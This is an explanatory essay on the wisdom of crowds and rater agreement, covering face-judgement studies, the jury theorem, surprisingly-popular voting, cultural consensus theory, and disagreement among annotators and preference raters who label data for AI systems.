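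Leivers and colleagues suggest that comparing two faces directly brings out small differences that ratings miss. This is plausible, but accuracy varied greatly from pair to pair. In the second experiment, 83 per cent of the men chose correctly for the easiest pair and only 20 per cent for the hardest, so four-fifths of the men agreed on the wrong woman in that pair. When the researchers averaged across pairs instead of across men, accuracy was not significantly above chance in either experiment. Testing sixty more men gives good evidence about what men think of these 17 pairs, but only more pairs could show whether the result holds for other women.

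Foo, Loncarevic and colleagues (2019), in *Sexual unfaithfulness can be judged with some accuracy*, had 1,516 people judge unfaithfulness from faces in the same collection. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was between 0.96 and 0.98 for both men's and women's faces. Average ratings explained 4 to 8 per cent of the variation in the men's reported infidelities and affairs with other people's partners, but none of the variation in the women's. Raters correctly treated masculine features as a sign of unfaithfulness in men. They also treated good looks as a sign of it, although the more attractive men reported fewer affairs with other people's partners.

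These studies all rely on people telling the truth about their own infidelity. The cheating experiment gives some reason for doubt, because students who worked longer past the bell were somewhat more likely to say they had never cheated on a test, although the relationship was not statistically significant. Even if the raters are accurate, their shared prejudice may have helped cause the behavior they detect. Slepian and Ames (2016) suggest that people who are treated as untrustworthy all their lives may come to behave that way.

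Trustworthiness may also be an unusually hard trait to judge. In *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2021) combined 58 studies with nearly 500,000 judgements of 24 attributes, including sex, social class and extraversion. They measured consensus with the intraclass correlation and found that, in studies using rating scales, judgements were much more accurate when consensus was high. They conclude that consensus is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, and give trustworthiness judged from faces as the exception. They also acknowledge that many of the studies tested attributes that researchers had reason to think were visible. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of accuracy for such attributes, but much weaker evidence when nobody knows whether the attribute is visible.

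### Why more raters do not help

How much averaging helps depends on how far raters share their errors. Suppose each rating is the true value plus a bias *b* that is the same for everyone and every item, plus an error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of *n* raters is

(1 ÷ *n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*].

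The first term in the brackets on the left adds up the raters' own variances, and the second adds up what each pair has in common. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

*b*² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*].

Only the last part shrinks as *n* grows. The table shows the variance when ρ is 0.2, and how many independent raters would give the same variance.

| Raters | Error variance, as a multiple of σ² | Equivalent number of independent raters |
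|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 5 |

The equivalent number of independent raters can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million raters are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that make similar mistakes. Any shared bias *b* adds further error.

Like the constant error of the bathroom scale, *b* does not change the order of the items. Correlated errors differ from item to item, so they can change the order. For example, a dishonest man with a naturally smiling face will fool most of the panel and move up the ranking.

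The ratings don't reveal either problem. Raters' disagreement about an item reflects only the error they don't share, (1 − ρ)σ². With 100 raters and ρ at 0.2, a researcher would calculate the variance of the average as 0.8σ² ÷ 100, or 0.008σ². The true variance is 0.208σ², so the average's typical error is about five times the calculated standard error, even if *b* is zero.

Guessing experiments show the effect of a shared bias, because the right answer is known. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) analyses experiments in which people estimated the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average estimate was 1.8 per cent too low for the strip and 28.4 per cent too low for the book. Larger groups were always more likely to come within 5 per cent of the strip's true length, but for the book, adding people beyond the best group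 size made an estimate that close less likely.

Suppose that guesses about the book follow a bell curve centred 28.4 per cent too low, with a standard deviation twice that bias. One person then has about a 6 per cent chance of coming within 5 per cent of the truth. The chance is 9 per cent for the average of four guesses, 4 per cent for sixteen, and practically zero for a hundred. Large groups do worse than small ones because their averages stay closer to the wrong number, so they are less often right by luck. The expected squared error still falls as the group grows, but never below the square of the bias.

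Many accounts of the "wisdom of crowds" assume that people's errors cancel out. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that this assumption is hard to verify, and tests it on professional forecasts of the American economy. The average forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasters in fewer than 70 per cent of the cases studied.

### Juries that share their evidence

A similar limit applies to votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result now known as the jury theorem. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters. It has two conditions:

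- **Competence:** each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
- **Independence:** once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's choice gives no clue to another's.

The majority in a group of three or more voters is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with eleven and 98 per cent with 101. The reverse holds when *p* is below 0.5. If *p* is 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 voters is right only 2 per cent of the time.

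The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have argued that the two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose a jury's main evidence is a letter that appears to be in the defendant's handwriting. If we take as given only that the defendant is innocent, the jurors' votes are not independent, because a forged letter would mislead them all. If we also take the letter as given, their votes may be independent, provided each juror thinks about it alone. But if the letter is a good forgery, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. A larger jury is more likely to reach the verdict that the letter supports, which may be false.

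The size of this effect depends on how often the evidence is misleading. Suppose that jurors are right with probability 0.7 in the 80 per cent of cases where the evidence points the right way, and with probability 0.3 in the other 20 per cent. A single juror is then right 62 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 jurors would be right 80 per cent of the time, whereas putting 0.62 into Condorcet's theorem would give 99 per cent. A larger jury with the same evidence would do no better, but a second, unrelated piece of evidence could raise the limit.

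### An answer more popular than people expect

If only a minority of voters know the truth, it is sometimes possible to identify them without checking the answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person to answer the question and estimate how many others will give each answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

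Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but can easily see why others would get it wrong. Suppose that 65 per cent say yes and predict on average that 83 per cent will do so, while the 35 per cent who say no predict 69 per cent. The average prediction for yes is

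0.65 × 83 + 0.35 × 69 = 78 per cent.

Only 65 per cent said yes, fewer than people had predicted. The correct answer, no, is "surprisingly popular" because 35 per cent chose it, while people had predicted 22 per cent.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the proof for a question with two possible answers. Let *A* be the share of people who would say yes if yes were correct, and *B* the share who would say yes if no were correct. Yes is more common when it is true, so *A* is larger than *B*. The proof assumes that everyone knows these two shares but not which one applies. An uncertain person's prediction of the share saying yes is a weighted average of *A* and *B*, so the average prediction lies between them. The actual share is therefore higher than predicted if yes is correct (*A*) and lower if no is correct (*B*). The argument doesn't require the majority to be right, because *B*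 can be above one half. In the Philadelphia example, *A* could be 95 per cent and *B* 65 per cent.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote, 24.2 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2 per cent fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average. These reductions are relative, so if a majority vote got 30 questions out of 100 wrong, the method would get about 24 wrong.

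The proof assumes a large crowd of honest people who understand how popular each answer would be in either case. People can easily misjudge this popularity. If 10 per cent of a crowd believe a conspiracy theory and everyone expects the figure to be 5 per cent, the theory is surprisingly popular but no more likely to be true. The method also works only if the truth affects how people answer. If nobody can see honesty in a face, *A* equals *B*, and predictions about other raters contain no information about who is honest.

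Prelec and colleagues suggest that panels could also use the method to judge scientific or artistic merit. The idea is attractive because a few experts may see something in a painting that most people miss, like the kinsmen who tasted iron and leather in the wine. But the proof assumes that a correct answer exists and influences what people say, which is exactly what people dispute about artistic merit.

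Questions with many possible answers create further difficulties. The original proof covers two-answer questions and some special cases, and *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) credits the general proof to a later paper by Prelec and McCoy. Five things can be ranked in 120 different orders, and nobody can sensibly predict how popular each order will be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version that needs much less information from each person. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends it to voters who rank only some of the options.

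### When consensus defines the right answer

For some questions, the right answer is whatever the group agrees on. Anthropologists often want to know what a community believes, such as which illnesses it considers contagious, but they have no answer key. In the 1980s, A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory, which jointly estimates the key and each person's knowledge of it.

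The simplest version uses true-or-false questions. It assumes that everyone in the group shares one set of cultural answers, that people answer independently given that set, and that all the questions are about equally hard. Person *i* knows an answer with probability *D*ᵢ, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people will match whenever they both know the answer, and half the time otherwise:

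probability of a match = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) ÷ 2.

Doubling the match rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of the two raters' competences. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 86 per cent of questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 70 per cent. The three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ana's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla. The researcher can then give Ana's answers the most weight when estimating the answer key.

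Nobody has checked any of these answers against the facts. Ana counts as competent because she agrees with others, so an expert who knows better than her neighbours would look like someone who knows little. If every question on a quiz were like the one about Philadelphia, people who knew the real capitals would be in the minority, and the estimated key would list common misconceptions. The surprisingly popular method could recover the true capitals, because it uses the minority's knowledge of what everyone else believes.

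Cultural consensus theory is appropriate when the question is about the group itself, such as what a word means to its speakers or what counts as rude. Even then, researchers have to check that the group shares one set of answers. If the pattern of matches shows two subgroups that agree internally but not with each other, a single answer key would misrepresent both. The theory is not appropriate when the answer depends on something outside the group. A village's consensus can establish that a plant is a local remedy for fever, but only a medical trial can establish that it works. Likewise, the average rating of a face can show how trustworthy the person looks to Portuguese adults, but not whether they should trust that person.

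## What does disagreement mean when people label text for AI systems?

A company that wants software to detect hateful posts usually starts by paying people, called annotators, to mark thousands of posts as hateful or not, then trains a model to give the same answers. Because the task has no answer key, several annotators label each post, and the company keeps the most common label as the "gold" label and discards the others. Developers also test finished models against gold labels, so an answer that matches the minority's label counts as an error.

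Under majority voting, a three-to-two split produces the same gold label as a unanimous vote. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that this method assumes each item has one true label, which disagreement obscures. Their example is a classifier that separates facts about religion from opinions about it. They expect nearly all annotators to label "Easter is a Christian holiday" as factual, so a majority vote does no harm there. But they expect annotators to split, in ways related to their backgrounds, over a remark that pities some miserable-looking men and ends "Bless them!"

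### Why annotators disagree

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish several causes of bad or conflicting labels, which can all look alike in the finished data. An annotator may make a mistake, such as noticing the word "great" when tired and marking a sarcastic review as positive. The item may be ambiguous, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", an example from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026). The instructions may not cover a case. One interviewee had worked on trial transcripts full of interruptions, and the coders could not tell whether to mark an exchange once or three times. Annotators may also have different values, so one person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not,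 even when the sentence and the instructions are clear.

Harvey and colleagues add a case in which an AI model writes some of the answers to a survey of human preferences. Those answers are useless, whatever their content, because they come from the wrong rater.

Each cause of disagreement needs its own remedy, and retraining annotators will not fix a vague instruction. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who blamed annotators for all low agreement, rejected their work and refused to pay them. When many annotators disagree at once, the cause is more likely to be the task than the annotators.

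### Splits that more raters do not remove

Much of the research on this question uses natural language inference. An annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

If disagreement about such pairs were only noise, ratings should cluster around a single answer as more people give them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 500 sentence pairs. Fifty people judged each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could have several peaks. For most pairs, the two models predicted the ten unseen ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the model with several peaks nearly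 always did better, so the extra peaks were not an accident of which ratings were used to fit it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already removed 14 raters whose answers correlated poorly with other people's, which should have made splits harder to find. But extra peaks also improve the fit when ratings cluster at one end of the slider, so they don't always indicate two groups of raters who disagree.

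A year later, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items came from two well-known inference collections, and the researchers chose these from items on which the original five annotators had split three to two. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25 per cent of these items in one collection and 32 per cent in the other. The changed labels make up about 4 and 5 per cent of the full collections, but the true figures could be higher because nobody relabelled the remaining items.

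Two items show why a larger panel helps in some cases and not in others. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. The original annotators voted three to two that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". If 93 per cent of people would say "neutral", a random panel of five will produce a majority against it about once in 300 items, so a collection of 10,000 can easily contain some accidents of this kind. In the other item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the question is whether they are falling to safety. The gold label was "entailment", but the new annotators split exactly 50 to 50, so the larger panel reveals the lack of a majority rather than correcting the label.

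### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Even when annotators persistently disagree, some of their labels may be mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 ChaosNLI items, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

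In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "entailment" and gave an explanation that mentioned five dollars. All four annotators later rejected that explanation, including the one who wrote it, who had presumably misread the price. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that reason.

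By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (15 per cent) were errors. The rate for ordinary data could be quite different, because ChaosNLI selected these items for disagreement.

| Labels included | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose author still accepted the explanation | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

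The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is more informative than the further rise to 0.69, because it came from annotators withdrawing only their own labels. The second rise is partly automatic, since deleting labels that other people reject also deletes disagreement. Even after those deletions, some items kept more than one label.

A withdrawn label can still be defensible. The fourth annotator had labelled the preprint item "contradiction", reasoning that 5 or 6 cents is not $5. This annotator later rejected that explanation, but two of the others accepted it. Reviewers may have kept bad answers, and because they read everyone's reasons before judging, they may also have dropped defensible ones when someone else's argument impressed them.

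Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data to find the sources of the disagreement. They modelled which annotators approved which explanations, and found that annotators differed greatly in how readily they gave approval. Items differed almost as much in how readily their explanations were approved. Some pairs of annotators also approved each other's work more than the other patterns would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that a separate truth for each annotator describes the task better than one shared truth.

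That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. One judge can be stricter than another without reading a sentence differently, and the study had only four judges. The pairs in the model also include the four cases in which people judged their own work, so some of the apparent sympathy between annotators may come from people favoring their own answers. Chew and colleagues note that two people may agree because they learned from the same examples or rely on the same shortcut. Their results do show that the disagreement was not all random and was only partly due to the items.

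### What rater groups explain

Stable differences between annotators may correspond to social groups. The DICES dataset collects ratings of how safe conversations with AI systems are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that its raters disagreed substantially and that demographic factors systematically predicted their disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) lists findings that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults are more likely than other people to rate random social media comments as toxic. The size of such differences depends on the item. Across eight countries, views on sexually explicit language varied strongly, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very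 harmful.

A real difference between groups can be a poor guide to how any one person will rate an answer. If 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, equally large, call an answer unsafe, group membership explains only 1 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. But a large panel from the first group would give the answer the gold label "unsafe", while one from the second would label it "safe". A small difference between groups can therefore determine the gold label when opinion is closely divided.

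### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Developers often hope that experts can settle questions that ordinary annotators cannot. Jafari and colleagues tested this with three certified psychiatrists, who rated AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each wrote 90 of the 360 answers. After the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, each scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model wrote it.

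| Quality | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every quality had an intraclass correlation well below 0.40, a common cutoff for poor agreement. Raters disagreed somewhat more on dangerous topics. Their ratings had a mean absolute deviation of about 0.60 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

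The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview afterwards, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

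Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical frameworks. Psychiatrist A considered first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. B also said that there is no objective test for a good response. The researchers doubt that more discussion would have helped, because they see all three positions as defensible and think pressure to agree would only have made the psychiatrists conform.

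The interviews explain the ratings of boundaries well, but the disagreement there is simpler than the negative alpha suggests. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low, but a constant gap between raters is enough to produce it. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, their ratings of the same answer would always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ only half the time. Alpha would be 1 − 1 ÷ 0.5 = −1, although the two never disagreed about which answer was better. It would help to ask separately whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, and whether it ought to say so, which is the question that divides A and C.

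The evidence for frameworks is weaker for the other qualities. Each framework belongs to a single psychiatrist, who described it only after finishing the ratings. Each psychiatrist rated every answer once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would have remained if they had rated the answers again a month later. Jafari and colleagues also cite C's average scores of more than 4.7 for severity and likelihood of harm as a sign of the same strict outlook, which assumes that higher scores mean more danger. But they describe 5 as the best score on every scale. If that is right, C thought the answers were almost harmless. Some of the disagreement may also concern unknown facts rather than values, since a long enough study could find out whether an answer leads people to seek help.

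### How to produce agreement

The psychiatrists could have agreed almost perfectly about boundaries if someone had given them C's rule. Annotation projects can raise agreement in several ways like this, and some make the labels worse.

**Strict definitions.** Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers concentrated on getting coders to agree, and they did, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. That might be acceptable in a count of injuries, but few viewers would accept it as a description of violence on television.

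The team coding the trial transcripts chose longer passages because coders agreed more often on them. A passage that mentioned three times that a woman wanted sex then counted as one mention. The interviewee regretted losing the repetitions, because a listener who hears such a claim repeatedly is more likely to be influenced by it.

In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) criticise studies of education in which annotators discuss their differences until kappa reaches a set value. One teacher may see a tutor's hint as good support, and another may think it gives away the answer. If they talk until one yields, the final labels no longer show that teachers disagree about such hints. Discussion helps annotators find careless mistakes, but only the kappa calculated beforehand measures how well independent annotators agree.

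**Removing raters.** Many projects exclude annotators who often disagree with the rest, which removes thoughtful dissenters as well as careless people. Nie and colleagues used a safer test, blocking annotators who did badly on items where more than 95 per cent of people had given the same answer, so nobody was blocked for taking an unpopular view of a hard item.

Removing hard items can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgements. If annotators agree on 95 per cent of 80 easy items and 50 per cent of 20 hard ones, overall agreement is 86 per cent. Without the hard items, it is 95 per cent.

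### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether a project should try to produce agreement depends on what its labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own views, as a survey does, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in the project's guidelines. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In a descriptive project, disagreement may be the main finding, and a low kappa does not indicate bad work.

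Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

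Annotators who were asked about criteria but given only a short definition agreed no better than those who gave their personal feelings, and disagreements in both groups tended to fall on the same posts. Detailed guidelines did raise agreement. Judging by the two columns of figures, the rarer label made up about 20 per cent of all labels in the first two groups and 17 per cent in the third, so the guidelines did not raise agreement simply by making nearly all the labels the same.

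The experiment shows that annotators can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one.

There is still a strong case for strict guidelines. When a social media company enforces a content policy, whether a user's post stays up should not depend on which annotator's taste the model learned. A written rule also lets outsiders see and object to the view the model applies, which a majority vote leaves unstated. Developers can also use each disagreement to find where the rule needs work.

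One objection to having annotators follow a set rule is that whoever chooses it may ignore the people it affects most. Another is that no guideline covers every post, so annotators use their own judgement for the rest. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which special instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate-speech labels.

Descriptive annotation makes it hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, and it requires many annotators for every item. One study that Röttger and colleagues mention recruited 641 people but collected their views on only 15 posts.

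Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets that follow neither approach. A project that gives annotators a short definition and then takes a majority vote has neither surveyed their opinions properly nor taught them a common rule. The middle row of the table suggests that the resulting labels reflect personal opinion, though they are presented as applying a standard.

### Annotation as measurement

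Even a good rule that annotators apply consistently may not capture what the developers care about. Thomas and colleagues imagine annotators who judge whether pupils are engaged in a lesson by whether they raise their hands. The annotators would agree closely, but a model trained on their labels would miss pupils who were engaged and didn't raise their hands.

Harvey and colleagues therefore argue that annotation is a kind of measurement and that developers should test it as one. A team should define the concept, design a procedure for detecting it, apply the procedure, and then check the reliability and validity of the results. To check the validity of labels for pupils' engagement, a team could test whether they predict how much the pupils learn. It could also look for information that the labels shouldn't contain. Researchers have found that a model can predict which annotator wrote particular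 examples in widely used language datasets, so the examples reflect the annotators' habits as well as the skill that the datasets are supposed to test.

Few projects check reliability with a retest. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, which found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. When the subject came up in an interview, one experienced annotator said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Most interviewees did calculate agreement between annotators. Several knew that agreement does not show whether labels are correct, but felt others would not accept their data without it.

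A retest probably can't distinguish unclear instructions from differences in values, although Harvey and colleagues suggest that it could. Someone who reads a vague instruction one way in March will probably read it the same way in April, just as the students who compared faces with "your mum" kept thinking of their own mothers. Written reasons are more useful for telling them apart. C's ratings of boundaries showed only that C was strict, and the rule C was applying became clear only in an interview.

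## How far do people agree on which AI answer is better?

When two people compare the same pair of AI answers, they typically pick the same one a little over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose at random. AI companies record large numbers of these choices, called preference labels, because most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer to check against.

### How people produce preference labels

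A developer collects two or more answers to a prompt from one or more models. A rater reads the answers, usually without knowing which model wrote them, and picks the better one or ranks them all. Some projects also let raters declare a tie, say how strongly they prefer an answer, or explain their choice. The developer saves each prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and uses many of these records to train a reward model to score answers.

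The prompts may come from real users. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Internal documents show that the contractors train the chatbot to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Some rating work is casual, and some is slow and requires expertise. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who spent about three days comparing answers for the platform Outlier. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from the work of 44 occupations, professionals took more than an hour on average to make a single comparison.

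Developers often ask for comparisons instead of scores because people use scoring scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both from experts judging aesthetic quality. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10 per cent of cases while another did so in 81 per cent. Comparisons remove the difference in generosity, and the experts' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared items in pairs. Their habits still differed, as one expert never called a tie and another called one in about a quarter of comparisons.

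### Reported agreement

The best-known agreement rates come from three early papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI model trained to write summaries that people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes similar work at Anthropic. In a more recent dataset, experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

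| Work | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI researchers with one another | Pick the better of two summaries | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with hired labellers | Pick the better of two summaries | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Labellers who produced the training data | Rank several answers, ties allowed | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Labellers who produced none of it | Rank several answers, ties allowed | 77.3% |
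| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | Pick the better of two replies | about 63% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Professionals in the relevant occupation | Rank pieces of work by people and models, ties allowed | 71% |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Experts with one another | Pick the better of two reports | 71.4% |

OpenAI screened the first group of InstructGPT labellers, partly for agreement with its researchers, but did not screen the second. Labellers in the second group still agreed with one another slightly more often, so screening does not explain why the agreement rates are as high as they are.

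The items changed between 2020 and 2026, so the similarity between the two years doesn't show that raters have stayed equally good. Lv and colleagues first removed reports with evident errors or muddled citations, then kept only the two best for each question. They wanted difficult pairs because a reward model learns little from an obvious contrast. As with the middling faces, people will agree less about these pairs than about a strong report and a bad one.

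Ties also make the rates hard to compare. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers dropped one annotator who agreed less with the others, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47. But in 63 per cent of the remaining disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68, equivalent to about 84 per cent agreement if each answer wins half the time.

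Suppose two raters disagree on 30 of 100 pairs. In about 19 of those, one rater calls a tie and the other picks an answer, and in the remaining 11 they pick opposite answers. Agreement is 70 per cent if all 30 count as disagreements, but nearly 80 per cent if a tie against a choice counts as half an agreement. Ties are common enough for this to matter. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where people compared scientific figures that AI systems had rebuilt, 30 per cent of the 4,270 judgements expressed no clear preference.

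### What 73 per cent can mean

Suppose that two raters agree on 73 per cent of pairs and that there are no ties. If a proportion *p* of people prefer one answer, two people chosen at random agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This equals 0.73 when *p* is about 0.84, so we would see 73 per cent agreement if opinion on every pair split 84 to 16. Each pair would then have a clear favourite, but a minority would prefer the other answer.

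The same rate would also result if everyone agreed on 46 per cent of the pairs and opinion on the other 54 per cent split evenly:

0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

In the second case, raters are evenly split on more than half the pairs, so a majority vote on those pairs is arbitrary. A developer could reasonably keep all the labels in the first case, but would want to treat the evenly split pairs differently in the second.

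Adding a third rater doesn't help distinguish the two cases. If the average rate of agreement between two raters is *a*, three raters will be unanimous on (3*a* − 1) ÷ 2 of the pairs, however opinion is distributed. Lv and colleagues collected at least three judgements per pair and report unanimity on 57.8 per cent of pairs. The formula predicts 57.1 per cent from their agreement rate of 71.4 per cent, so the unanimity figure adds almost no information to the agreement rate. With four or more raters, the unanimity rate begins to differ between the two cases.

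| Result | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters unanimous | 60% | 60% |
| Four raters unanimous | 50% | 53% |
| Four raters split 2–2 | 11% | 20% |
| Ten raters unanimous | 17% | 46% |
| Ten raters split 5–5 | 1% | 13% |

Real data probably lie between these extremes. *Aligned Machine* (2026) asked people to judge similarity rather than quality. It collected at least 11 judgements on each of 75 pairs, and no pair was unanimous. The average variance was 0.20, compared with 0.25 for an even split. If every pair had been either unanimous or evenly split, there should have been roughly 9 to 15 unanimous pairs. So for those pairs at least, the agreement did not come from a subset of obvious cases. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a design that could show whether the same is true of AI answers, in which 100 annotators each judge all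 400 pairs of an AI answer and a real one from an online platform.

When raters split evenly between two answers, half may firmly prefer each one, or all of them may be undecided and choose at random. Even with a hundred raters, the only way to tell which is to ask the same people to compare the answers again.

### Why people choose differently

Many disagreements have recognisable causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs on which annotators had chosen opposite answers and sorted the causes into four classes:

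- **Underspecified tasks:** the prompt allows several readings, and each answer follows a different one. A request for "a short history of Georgia" could be about the country or the American state.
- **Response style:** the answers differ in length, format or complexity. One person likes a bulleted summary and another wants the full explanation.
- **Refusals:** one answer complies with a risky request and the other declines, or both decline in different ways.
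- **Errors:** an annotator overlooks a false statement or some other fault.

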